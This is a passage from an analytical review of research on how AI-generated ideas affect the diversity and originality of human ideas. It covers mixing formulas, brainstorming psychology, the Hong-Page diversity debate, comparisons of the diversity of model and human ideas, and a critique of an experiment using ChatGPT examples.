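| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.600 | 3 |
| 75% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% | 0.525 | 3 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 | 3 |

Diversity rises until the model supplies a quarter of the ideas, returns to its starting level when it supplies half, and then falls well below that level. Quality stays the same throughout. Two experiments with the same model could therefore find opposite effects on diversity because one had a low share of AI ideas and the other a high share.

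The peak comes at 25% because that is where the model's ideas stop being more unusual than the human ones. When the model's ideas make up 10% of the pool, their average distance from a randomly drawn idea is 0.67, compared with 0.61 for human ideas. At 25%, both averages are 0.625. At 50%, the model's ideas are more ordinary, with an average distance of 0.55 compared with 0.65 for human ideas.

Adding a small share of model ideas increases diversity only if D_AH is greater than D_H. At a share of 1%, nearly 2% of the pairs are mixed but only one pair in 10,000 consists of two model ideas, so the model's repetitiveness hardly matters at first. If D_AH were 0.55 instead of 0.70, the model's ideas would be closer to the human ideas, on average, than the human ideas are to each other, and diversity would fall from the start, reaching 0.569 at a share of 25%.

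A repetitive source can still add diversity if its ideas are different enough from people's. If every embedding has length 1 and the measure is cosine distance, 2D_AH − D_H − D_A equals the squared straight-line distance between the centroids of the two sources. The source adds diversity when this squared distance exceeds D_H − D_A, the amount by which people are more varied than the model. In the example, the squared distance is 0.40 and D_H − D_A is 0.20, so the model adds diversity. A source that is more varied than people always meets this condition, because D_H − D_A is then negative.

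The formula is exact for Rao's diversity and nearly exact for the mean pairwise distance in a large pool. It does not hold for the median distance, because the median of a mixed set of distances is not a weighted average of the medians of the separate sets. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the median distance as their main measure.

It also works for pools in which people write every idea. The second source is then the people who used AI. If they all copy its answers, D_A is the diversity of those answers. For weaker influence, Nguyen and colleagues use a number λ between 0 and 1. A fraction λ of the AI users' ideas resemble the model's, and the rest resemble what people would have written without it. The effective share is then λ times x. In the example, if half the people use the model and it determines half of their ideas, the effective share is 25% and diversity is at its peak. If everyone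 uses the model and it still determines half of their ideas, the effective share is 50% and the gain disappears.

This treatment leaves out ideas that neither the person nor the model would have had alone, which Nguyen and colleagues describe with a separate term. It also assumes that the model doesn't affect people who don't use it. But AI-written ideas may reach everyone through passive exposure, which can change D_H itself.

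### Association, fixation and convergence

Psychologists studied the effects of seeing other people's ideas long before language models existed. *How the group affects the mind* (Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) describes thinking up ideas as a repeated search of memory. In its model, SIAM (search for ideas in associative memory), a person begins each search by activating some relevant knowledge, then uses it to produce ideas. For example, someone thinking of uses for a tire may recall that it floats and come up with a raft and a boat bumper. Searches that produce nothing help determine how long the person keeps trying.

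Another person's suggestion can help at the first stage. If someone mentions a drum, a listener who was thinking only about floating may start thinking about sound and arrive at a wind chime, which neither had in mind. In *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, Brown and Paulus (2002) used computer simulations of this kind of memory and concluded that groups can reach ideas that people working alone are less likely to have. Real groups often do worse than people working alone, partly because members must wait for their turn to speak, which interferes with both stages of the search. Brown and Paulus recommend exchanging ideas in writing or by computer, alternating between solitary and group work, and mixing people with different backgrounds. A list of AI-written ideas resembles a written exchange in that nobody has to wait for a turn to speak.

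Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2002), in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, showed participants either varied ideas or ideas that were similar in meaning. Seeing varied ideas led people to produce more varied ideas, while seeing similar ones led them to produce more ideas within each category. However, if a thousand people see the same varied list, each may cover more categories while their answers become more like one another's.

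Seeing ideas can also narrow a search. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith named *design fixation*, designers' tendency to reuse the features of an example they have seen, even bad features. A person who has just read "a tire as a planter" may spend the next minute thinking about planters. The quality of the examples also seems to matter for some people. *The effects of individual cognitive ability and idea stimulation* (2006) reports that good examples could improve the performance of people with high cognitive ability and poor examples could worsen it, while people with low cognitive ability did poorly with either.

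Association and fixation both make a person's ideas depend on what they saw, so they can produce the same measured similarity. Association can lead the person to a different kind of object, such as from the drum to a wind chime, while fixation keeps them on close variations, such as a slightly larger drum. Researchers who record only the final idea may be unable to tell which process produced it.

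These effects can accumulate in a group. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010), 44 students invented products in groups of four. In one arrangement, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, called the hybrid structure, members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Judges classified each idea on three dimensions, such as the type of product and its main benefit, and counted how many it shared with the previous idea. The average was 2.41 in the groups that worked together throughout and 2.20 in the hybrid groups, a small but statistically significant difference. Ideas that built on earlier ones were no better, and by one analysis they were worse.

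An outside idea can interrupt this convergence. If the last five people in a response chain have all proposed footwear, the next person will probably see five kinds of footwear. Replacing some of them with AI-written ideas about music or gardening gives that person another place to start. Even an ordinary idea can do this, so the interruption can raise diversity without raising originality.

Interrupting every chain of ideas with the same outside ideas can make each chain more varied but the whole pool less diverse. Suppose ten separate chains contain 20 ideas each, so only about 10% of all pairs join ideas from the same chain. If the outside ideas raise the average distance within chains from 0.40 to 0.50 but lower the average distance between chains from 0.65 to 0.63, the average across all pairs falls from 0.626 to 0.618.

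### One source for many people

One friend's habits affect only the few people who ask that friend for ideas, but a model's tendencies affect everyone who asks it. If a million people separately ask a model for ideas and it proposes a planter in a fifth of its answers, about 200,000 of them will receive that suggestion.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, treat sources of inspiration as congestible resources. A shortcut through side streets saves time for the first drivers who find it, but not once everyone takes it. Azad and Baten define a model's *excess crowding*, Δ, as the amount by which two of its outputs are on average more similar than two human outputs for the same task. If the model's outputs are no more similar than people's, Δ is zero. Otherwise, a user's expected loss from no longer standing out is

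cost = γ(1 − e^(−XΔ))

where X is the number of other people using the model and γ is the value of being distinctive. With Δ = 0.01, ten other users cost a person about 10% of that value, 100 cost 63%, and 500 cost over 99%. Using the model is worthwhile if it improves the person's work by more than this cost. It may therefore be a good choice for early users and a bad one later, although the model itself has not changed. The exact numbers depend on simplifying assumptions, including that each additional user creates an independent risk of overlap.

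On this account, sharing a source of ideas reduces variety only when the source is less varied than the population it replaces. If a model answered each request like a different randomly chosen person, everyone could use it and the pool of ideas would remain as varied as before.

Azad and Baten's measure compares the distances within each source but leaves out the distance between sources, which matters when few people use the model. In the example above, the model is two-thirds as diverse as people (0.40 against 0.60), so it counts as a source of excess crowding. Yet the combined pool is more diverse than human ideas alone as long as the model supplies less than half of the ideas. Their comparison is a better guide when nearly everyone uses the model, because the pool's diversity then approaches D_A.

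### The best idea in the pool

A more varied pool of ideas may contain a better best idea even if the average idea gets no better. This matters to a firm that will build only one or two of them. In the model of Girotra and colleagues, the quality of the chosen idea depends on the average quality of the ideas, how many there are, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can recognize the good ones.

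If the ideas are independent and their quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best idea is the average plus a number of standard deviations that depends only on how many ideas there are.

| Number of independent ideas | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose ideas are scored for quality on a ten-point scale, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Going from 10 ideas to 20 raises the expected score of the best idea from about 7.3 to 7.8, while the average stays at 5. Keeping 10 ideas but increasing the standard deviation by about a fifth would have nearly the same effect.

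Diversity matters here because the figures in the table assume that the ideas are independent. If 20 ideas are actually 10 ideas that two people each had, the expected best is 1.54 standard deviations above the average, not 1.87. Similar ideas can cause a milder version of this problem because they may succeed or fail together. If the correlation between the quality of any two ideas is r, the figure in the table is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the expected best of 20 ideas is only 1.32 standard deviations above the average, about the same as for six or seven independent ideas. A more varied pool can therefore be worth more if its ideas succeed or fail more independently.

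In Girotra and colleagues' experiment, comparing only average quality would have missed most of the benefit of hybrid groups. These groups produced about 28 ideas in half an hour, while groups that worked together throughout produced about 12. A panel of MBA students rated the ideas' business value from 1 to 10. The hybrid groups' ideas averaged only 0.27 points higher overall, but their five best ideas averaged 0.85 points higher (6.03 against 5.18).

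But someone has to identify the best idea, and the students were bad at this. The correlation between the groups' rankings and the judges' was below 0.2 under both arrangements. The five ideas that the hybrid groups selected had an average business value of 4.63, no better than the 4.79 average for all their ideas, and the hybrid groups' advantage over the others disappeared on this measure. Their selected ideas still did better than the other groups' on potential customers' intent to buy.

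Poor selection greatly reduces the value of a larger or more varied pool. If judged and true quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, the idea that seems best out of 10 is on average only 0.31 standard deviations better than the average idea, and the idea that seems best out of 20 is 0.37 better. Doubling the pool therefore gains only a fifth of the 0.33 standard deviations that a perfect judge would gain. A firm that can test its ideas cheaply has much more to gain from variety than one that must rely on a group's first impression.

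### Variety of meaning and spread of quality

The argument so far assumes that ideas with similar meanings have similar quality. Girotra and colleagues give a reason to expect this: an idea's value depends on the need it meets and the solution it offers, and similar ideas share one or both. If they are right, quality should usually vary more in a pool of unrelated ideas than in a pool of near-duplicates.

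Their own data only partly support this. Groups whose members built on one another's ideas had a narrower spread of quality when the researchers measured quality by intent to buy, but building on ideas had no effect on the spread when they measured it by business value. The researchers call the result inconclusive. Embeddings might show an even weaker link, since a tire sandal with a strap and one without are almost the same in meaning, even though the sandal needs the strap to stay on the foot.

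The most unusual ideas in a pool are also not necessarily the best. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) studied 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from five groups of students. They had 230 raters sort lists of ideas into groups of similar ones, then compared the sizes of the resulting clusters with the students' ratings of the ideas. Ideas from larger clusters received significantly higher ratings in five of ten tests, and no test found a significant advantage for ideas from smaller clusters. This may be because many people propose similar products when many people have the same need.

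A varied pool is still useful because it gives a firm several separate chances of success, but diversity doesn't measure how good the best idea is. To measure that, a study needs to have people rate the ideas and then compare the top ratings in pools of equal size.

Kornish and Ulrich also estimated how many different ideas such groups could produce. They adapted a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations from how often released fish are caught again, counting duplicate ideas instead of recaught fish. By their stricter definition of a duplicate, between 87% and 96% of the ideas in each set were unique, and the estimated totals ranged from about 1,100 for classroom technologies to 2,700 for web products. People working separately on a broad task may therefore repeat each other so little that an outside source of ideas can't reduce repetition much. It could reduce repetition more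 when the task is narrow or the group has already converged.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for diversity in a 2004 paper, arguing that a group of varied problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual solvers, or in their words, "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson describes their argument in detail and rejects it in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014).

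Hong and Page supported the claim with a simulation. In it, 2,000 points lie around a circle, each with a random value, and the task is to find the point with the highest value. A solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. This solver checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries 4 steps, then 13, then 12 again, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck. There are 6,840 possible solvers, and ten chosen at random did better together than the ten that did best individually. Hong and Page's explanation is that the best solvers are alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

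They also proved that a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a much larger crowd. The proof assumes that no solver ever moves to a worse point, that each one sometimes fails to find the best point, and that whenever one is stuck short of the best point, some other solver can improve on its position.

Thompson's main objection is that this conclusion is little more than a restatement of the assumptions. Suppose there are six kinds of solver and we choose a group by rolling a die 50 times. The group will almost certainly include all six kinds, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best point. If we instead roll the die 10,000 times and pick the 50 best solvers from the results, they will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best kind, which do no better than one copy. The random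 group wins because it contains the best solver and all the others. Page had applied the theorem to hiring, but it is no guide for employers because they can't hire 50 identical copies of one applicant. Thompson also found an error in the theorem as published: if two points can have equal values, a solver may move between them without improving anything.

The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so it has to be judged separately. Thompson reproduced its result but attributed it to randomness, which is known to improve many algorithms. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by comparing their lists position by position. When Thompson built groups with the greatest possible diversity by this measure, they did worse than the median random group. Thompson argues that they should have done better if diversity were the cause.

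In reply, the philosopher Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defended the role of diversity and argued that the dispute depends on how one measures it. In Thompson's examples, the solvers (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6) count as completely different because no position matches, even though they use the same three step lengths. Thompson's ten best solvers together use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the ten random ones use 19. A group can get the maximum diversity score with only ten step lengths, so the poor results of Thompson's specially built groups do not rule out an advantage from using more of them.

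The simulation's outcome also depends on how random the values on the circle are, as Patrick Grim and colleagues found when they varied it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). When neighboring points have similar values, skill on one part of the circle carries over to another, and the best individuals can outperform the random group. The replies therefore support diversity as a possible explanation of the simulation, but they do not establish the theorem as a general law about people.

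Even where the simulation's result holds, it applies only loosely to a list of ideas. The simulated solvers always pick the better of two points, and each continues from the best point found so far. Researchers testing a drug or engineers tuning an engine may come close to these conditions, because they can measure whether a change helped. The students who invented products for Girotra and colleagues could not measure this. They ranked their own ideas poorly, and building on earlier ideas did not make the new ones better.

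## How varied AI ideas are compared with human ideas

Researchers can measure how varied a model's ideas are without involving users, by asking the model for many ideas and comparing them with ideas from people who did the same task alone. This shows how good and how varied the model's ideas are, but not what people do after seeing them. People may ignore a suggestion, rewrite it or combine it with something else. Most of these comparisons also don't measure how different AI ideas are from human ideas, so they can't show whether adding a small share of AI ideas would make a pool of human ideas more diverse.

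### Product ideas from students and GPT-4

Terwiesch and colleagues took their 200 student ideas from an MBA course taught in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had to invent products for college students that could sell for $50 or less, such as a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds away for walking. In 2023 the researchers gave GPT-4 the same task. It produced 100 ideas from the instructions alone and 100 more from a prompt that included six successful ideas from earlier classes.

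Potential customers preferred GPT-4's ideas. Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's first set and 49.3% for its second. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas. The six examples may have helped, but 15% of the ideas it produced without them made the top 40, compared with 2.5% of the students' ideas. Raters found the students' ideas slightly more novel, giving them an average of 40.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36.7 and 36.1 for the two GPT-4 sets.

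The students' ideas were much more varied, with a mean pairwise cosine distance of 0.773, against 0.585 and 0.572 for GPT-4. Even so, GPT-4 supplied most of the best ideas. This may be partly because it tended not to suggest the kinds of products that customers didn't want. The farther a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the lower its purchase intent.

The researchers then measured diversity in data from three other teams, bringing the total to five datasets. The AI pools were less diverse than the human pools in all 16 comparisons, and two other measures of diversity gave the same result each time. The gap was smallest for GPT-3 on the Alternate Uses Task, where the mean similarity was 0.17 for people and 0.19 for the model. It was largest when GPT-4 looked for unmet needs that a business could serve by reusing materials. The mean similarity on that task was 0.25 for people and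 0.45 to 0.64 for GPT-4, depending on the prompt.

The effects ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 5.5 is enormous by the usual standards of psychology, but d is large here because each idea's score was its average similarity to the rest of its pool. Such averages vary little from idea to idea, so the standard deviation is small. The raw similarities are easier to interpret.

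### Later models and separate sessions

Terwiesch and colleagues also gave the product task to newer models, released up to February 2025, and randomly sampled 100 of the 2,000 ideas from each model.

| Source of the product ideas | Mean pairwise cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Equal mix of four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.752 |
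| Gemini 2.0 Pro (February 2025) | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

GPT-4 Turbo closed about nine-tenths of the diversity gap between the original GPT-4 and the students, so the paper's claim that no single model came close to human diversity seems too harsh. Progress was uneven, however. One of the newest models, o3-mini, produced the least varied ideas of any model because it kept proposing desk organizers.

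The mix of four models did best, and its diversity was not significantly different from the students'. The four models averaged about 0.74 on their own, while the mix reached 0.763. Ideas from two different models must therefore have been about 0.77 apart on average, as far apart as the ideas of two students.

The last row of the table matters most for homogenization because it matches a hundred people each asking a chatbot for one idea. In that row, GPT-4o wrote each idea in a new session, and its diversity was 0.452, down from 0.679 when it wrote ideas in batches of 100. The other rows all used batches of 100, which probably forced the models past their most likely answers, so the near-human figures better describe one person asking for a hundred ideas.

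The researchers tried several ways of making GPT-4o's ideas more varied:

- Asking it to draft short ideas and revise them for variety raised diversity from 0.679 to 0.698.
- Adding a random design constraint, such as that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope, raised it to 0.735.
- Giving it a problem that a student had identified and asking for a different solution raised it to 0.739.
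- Assigning random personas worked best, at 0.757.
- Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt had almost no effect (0.686).
- Telling the model twice to make each idea "bolder" lowered diversity to 0.575, partly because it added scents to many of the products.

They measured only diversity in these tests, so the more varied ideas may have been worse.

Generating more ideas also helped GPT-4o cover the range of student ideas, but slowly. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. That is still more than the average distance between two GPT-4o ideas from separate sessions, so most student ideas had no close match even among a thousand AI ideas. The researchers nevertheless describe the decrease as approaching human-level coverage.

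### Do different models have the same ideas?

If different models had different ideas, people could avoid homogenization by using different chatbots. Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested this in *We're Different, We're the Same* with 22 models and 102 people. Their statistical comparisons used seven of the models, each from a different company. They used the Alternate Uses Task and two others. Forward Flow asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before, and the Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

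| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models and people had similar originality scores, based on semantic distance. On all three tests, answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people. Asking the models for bold, original answers and promising them $200 for the highest score raised the semantic distance between their answers on the Alternate Uses Task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the distance between people's answers.

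Part of the gap may come from the style of the answers. Wenger and Kenett joined all of a participant's uses for an object into one text before computing its embedding, so a shared style could make whole lists look alike. When they kept only one-word answers, the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. With seven models, there are also only 21 pairs per object, so the result depends heavily on which models they chose.

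These findings seem to conflict with the success of the mixed pool of product ideas. This may be because models share their most obvious ideas but differ in their later ones. Wenger and Kenett collected one list per model for each object, while the mixed pool drew at random from batches of 100. Neither team tested this explanation.

Similar results appear in longer writing. Wenger and Kenett cite a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which college essays written by GPT models contributed fewer new ideas than human essays and were more alike. If each additional GPT essay adds fewer new ideas than a human essay would, the gap in total ideas widens as the collection grows.

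### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models each respond 50 times to 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

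The researchers did not collect human responses. They compared their figures with the similarity of responses to *different* requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that because of their shared topic. They measured the similarity of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with about 61% of all pairs of responses to the same request. The models' answers are therefore more alike than the shared topic alone would make them, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

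Counts of how often each idea appears are easier to interpret than a similarity score of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors for time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 responses from that study, 90% compared time to a river and only about 3% to weaving. In 750 new responses from 15 other models, 80% used the river metaphor. This is strong evidence of repetition, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

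People may also favor the river comparison, since it goes back to ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from online workers to check, but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Their criticism does not apply to the product ideas or to Wenger and Kenett's tests, where people did the same tasks as the models.

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open-weight models released from 2024 to 2026, three from each of five families. The distance between different models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings of whole responses, but rose by 9.6% when responses were matched sentence by sentence. The second method also correlated better with human judgments of meaning (0.61 against 0.42, on 90 pairs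 of responses). The trend within each model was clearer. Newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, which covered wording and format as well as content.

### Estimating crowding before anyone uses a model

To calculate excess crowding, Δ, Azad and Baten define the crowding of two ideas with cosine similarity c as (1 + c)/2. If κ_H is the average crowding between two people's ideas and κ_A the average between two of the model's, Δ is κ_A − κ_H when this is positive. They also calculate a ratio:

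ρ = (1 − κ_A) ÷ (1 − κ_H)

The ratio ρ is the model's mean cosine distance divided by people's. A value of 1 means the model's ideas are as varied as people's, and 0.5 means they are half as varied. For smartphone slogans, κ_H was about 0.60 and κ_A for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 0.93, so Δ was 0.33 and ρ was 0.18.

The human ideas were 87 very short stories from Reddit, 109 people's uses for five objects, and 95 people's slogans. The researchers asked each model for 50 answers for every story prompt, object and product, requesting them one at a time.

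| Model | ρ for stories | ρ for uses of objects | ρ for slogans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

All nine values of ρ are well below 1, and no model produced the most varied ideas on every task. Prompting with different personalities raised ρ in eight of the nine cases, so ρ depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model.

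The size of the gap depends on what counts as overlap. When Azad and Baten grouped uses of objects that expressed the same idea, ρ rose to 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude and 0.94 for Gemini. Two of Gemini's answers were almost as likely to name different uses as two people's answers were, even though the embeddings of Gemini's answers were much closer together.

With ten other users, Azad and Baten's formula estimates a loss of 73% to 96% of the value of being distinctive. The formula treats Δ as the extra chance that another user's idea will duplicate yours, but cosine similarity doesn't measure that chance. Even two ideas with a cosine similarity of 0 have a crowding of 0.5. The grouped answers fit the formula better, because crowding is then the probability that two answers name the same use. The method also assumes that people's finished work will overlap as much as the model's raw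 answers do. If people edit heavily or choose differently among suggestions, the loss will be smaller.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do not reliably produce more varied ideas. In the product task, DeepSeek R1's ideas were more varied than those of DeepSeek V3, the model it was built from (0.752 against 0.700). But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, produced the least varied ideas of all the models.

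More recent tests compare the same model with reasoning on and off, mostly on research ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that reasoning lowered entropy from 0.658 to 0.481, meaning that ideas were spread less evenly across different kinds of research opportunity. Reasoning also made the mix of ideas less like the human one, raising the total variation distance between them from 0.382 to 0.590 (0 means identical mixes and 1 means mixes with nothing in common). In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three of the four 2026 models tested (Qwen, GLM and Nemotron) produced better individual ideas but less varied sets with reasoning on.

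Newer models' ideas are not clearly more varied on other tasks either. Schaeffer and colleagues studied 15 models, many from 2025 and 2026. Metaphors by the same model on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.805, about the level that Jiang and colleagues had found. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still converged on digital and technological solutions.

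*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the diversity of the first ideas produced by different people and in separate model sessions. People's first ideas were substantially more diverse than those of a model without a persona. The researchers also gave models the personas of ordinary people. The first ideas from these personas were less diverse with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, than with the older model.

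## The experiment that found AI ideas made human ideas different but not better

Even if a model's ideas are more alike than people's, reading them can lead people to write more varied ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2023 and published the results in August 2025. Their 844 volunteers, from 48 countries, wrote 3,414 unusual uses for a tire, a pair of pants, a shoe, a table or a bottle after looking at six examples. Some of the examples came from ChatGPT-3.5, the newest free version at the time.

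When four of the six examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas differed slightly more from one another but were no more original. The statistical evidence for both findings is weaker than the paper suggests, and its explanation for the rise in diversity does not fit the data well.

### How ideas passed down a chain

Each participant saw six uses for an object, ranked them by creativity, and then wrote one use of their own. The main figure in Ashkinaze and colleagues shows the number of examples in each of the five conditions.

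| Condition | Examples from ChatGPT | Examples from people | AI ideas labeled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 6 | no AI ideas to label |
| Low exposure, labeled | 2 | 4 | yes |
| Low exposure, unlabeled | 2 | 4 | no |
| High exposure, labeled | 4 | 2 | yes |
| High exposure, unlabeled | 4 | 2 | no |

The human examples were the most recent ideas from the same response chain, while the AI examples were random ChatGPT ideas for that object. In a high-exposure chain about tires, for instance, the tenth person saw the eighth and ninth people's ideas, plus four random ideas from ChatGPT. The tenth person's idea then became an example for the eleventh.

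The first person in a chain had no predecessors, so the researchers filled the slots for human ideas with ideas from earlier studies. These seed ideas dropped out one by one as participants added their own. In the control condition, the second person saw five seeds and one new idea, and from the seventh person on, every example came from someone in the chain. After 20 people, the researchers started a new chain. They ran seven chains for each object in each condition, 175 in all.

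Each volunteer could do up to five tasks, each with a different object and condition, and completed four on average. They received no money, but the researchers promised to tell them how creative they were compared with other people and with AI. About 41% came from the newsletter of Creative Mornings, an organization for creative professionals, and 35% from a Reddit forum about interesting websites. The results therefore describe people interested in creativity or technology better than they describe the general public.

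The researchers shortened ChatGPT's answers because long ones would have revealed which ideas came from AI. With the original prompt, ChatGPT's ideas averaged 25 words, compared with fewer than 5 for ideas people had written in earlier studies. When the researchers asked for five-word answers, the average fell to 4.4. Participants therefore saw ideas without the detail that ChatGPT normally adds.

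Ashkinaze and colleagues call this passive exposure because nobody told participants to use the examples, but ranking six ideas takes more attention than scrolling past them. Participants also learned from the instructions that they would see ideas from people and from ChatGPT, so those in the unlabeled conditions could guess that some examples were AI-written. Because each person moved through several conditions, someone writing an idea about tires in the control condition may have read ChatGPT's ideas about shoes a few minutes earlier. Any lasting influence from those ideas would have reduced the measured differences between conditions.

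Because the experiment ran on the open internet, many visitors arrived from Reddit on July 8, 2023, and some submitted repetitive or profane answers. The researchers added a word filter and later removed 36 profane ideas from the analysis. The number removed did not differ significantly between conditions, but some participants had seen profane examples before the filter was added.

### Originality did not change

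The researchers scored each idea with the early version of OCSAI, the program trained on human originality ratings from 1 to 5. The average scores in the five conditions were almost the same (F = 0.12, p = 0.97). F compares the differences between conditions with those expected by chance and is usually near 1 when the conditions have no effect.

| Compared with control | Difference in originality | Approximate 95% interval |
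|---|---|---|
| Low exposure, labeled | +0.01 | −0.21 to 0.23 |
| Low exposure, unlabeled | +0.02 | −0.20 to 0.24 |
| High exposure, labeled | −0.03 | −0.25 to 0.20 |
| High exposure, unlabeled | +0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |

The standard errors are about 0.11, so the confidence intervals extend about 0.22 points in each direction. In most of these comparisons, the data are compatible with a true gain or loss of 0.2 points. Scores in the researchers' comparison of AI ideas and earlier human ideas had a standard deviation of about 0.75, so 0.2 points is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Because an effect of that size is small but not negligible, Ashkinaze and colleagues overstate the result by calling it a "high-powered" null finding.

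The uncertainty is larger than you might expect from more than 3,000 ideas because the statistical model allows each of the 25 combinations of object and condition to have its own average. Each condition's estimate therefore depends mainly on five averages, one per object. If every idea were an independent observation, the standard error would be about 0.04.

That model's intervals may be too wide, because it has no separate term for the object. Some objects lead to more original ideas than others. In the earlier human data and ChatGPT's ideas, shoe ideas scored about 0.3 points higher than tire ideas. Every condition used the same five objects, so these differences cancel out when conditions are compared, but they still add to the model's noise. This would also explain why F was so far below 1. A model with a term for the object might limit the effect on originality to a range even closer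 to zero than the published intervals.

One hint of a decline appeared in the labeled high-exposure condition, where originality fell by 0.015 points per step relative to the control condition, which would add up to about 0.3 points over a whole chain. However, trends did not differ significantly among the five conditions in a joint test (p = 0.16), and the researchers reasonably chose not to interpret the decline.

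### Were ChatGPT's ideas better to begin with?

Before the experiment, the researchers used the same program to score 1,500 of ChatGPT's ideas and 1,500 ideas that people had written in earlier studies. ChatGPT's ideas scored 0.62 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.67). The lack of any gain is surprising because participants seem to have read better ideas than people usually produce, yet learned nothing from them.

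But the experiment's participants differed from the people in the earlier studies. They were volunteers with an unusual interest in creativity or technology, and they had to write only one idea for each object. The coefficients in the researchers' statistical models imply an average originality score of about 2.7 for the earlier human ideas, 3.3 for ChatGPT's ideas, and 3.6 for an idea from a typical control participant who spent a minute on the task. This rough calculation suggests that the volunteers' ideas were already at least as original as ChatGPT's, so on this measure they may have had little to learn from ChatGPT-3.5.

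The experiment does not rule out that the same examples could have helped less original writers, or people working on a task at which ChatGPT had an advantage.

The experiment also can't show whether the ideas became more useful, because the researchers scored only originality. If the AI examples led someone to replace "wear a tire as a hat" with "use a tire as the base of a sturdy stool", the score could fall even though the new idea was better.

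### A small rise in diversity

The researchers measured collective diversity as the median cosine distance between ideas for the same object in the same condition. They multiplied the distances by 100, so one point in the results below equals a cosine distance of 0.01. They left out the first six ideas in each chain because the conditions began with different numbers of seeds.

| Compared with control | Change in median distance | Change in mean distance | Cliff's delta for the median |
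|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, labeled | +1.21 | +1.34 | 0.31 |
| High exposure, unlabeled | +0.81 | +0.90 | 0.26 |
| Low exposure, labeled | +0.47 | +0.34 | 0.11 |
| Low exposure, unlabeled | −0.61 | −0.46 | −0.06 |

Cliff's delta is the chance that a diversity value picked at random from one condition is higher than one picked at random from another, minus the chance that it is lower. A delta of 0.31 means that the labeled high-exposure condition had the higher value in about 65% of such comparisons. Each value describes a sample of 50 ideas, so this does not mean that 65% of people had more distinctive ideas.

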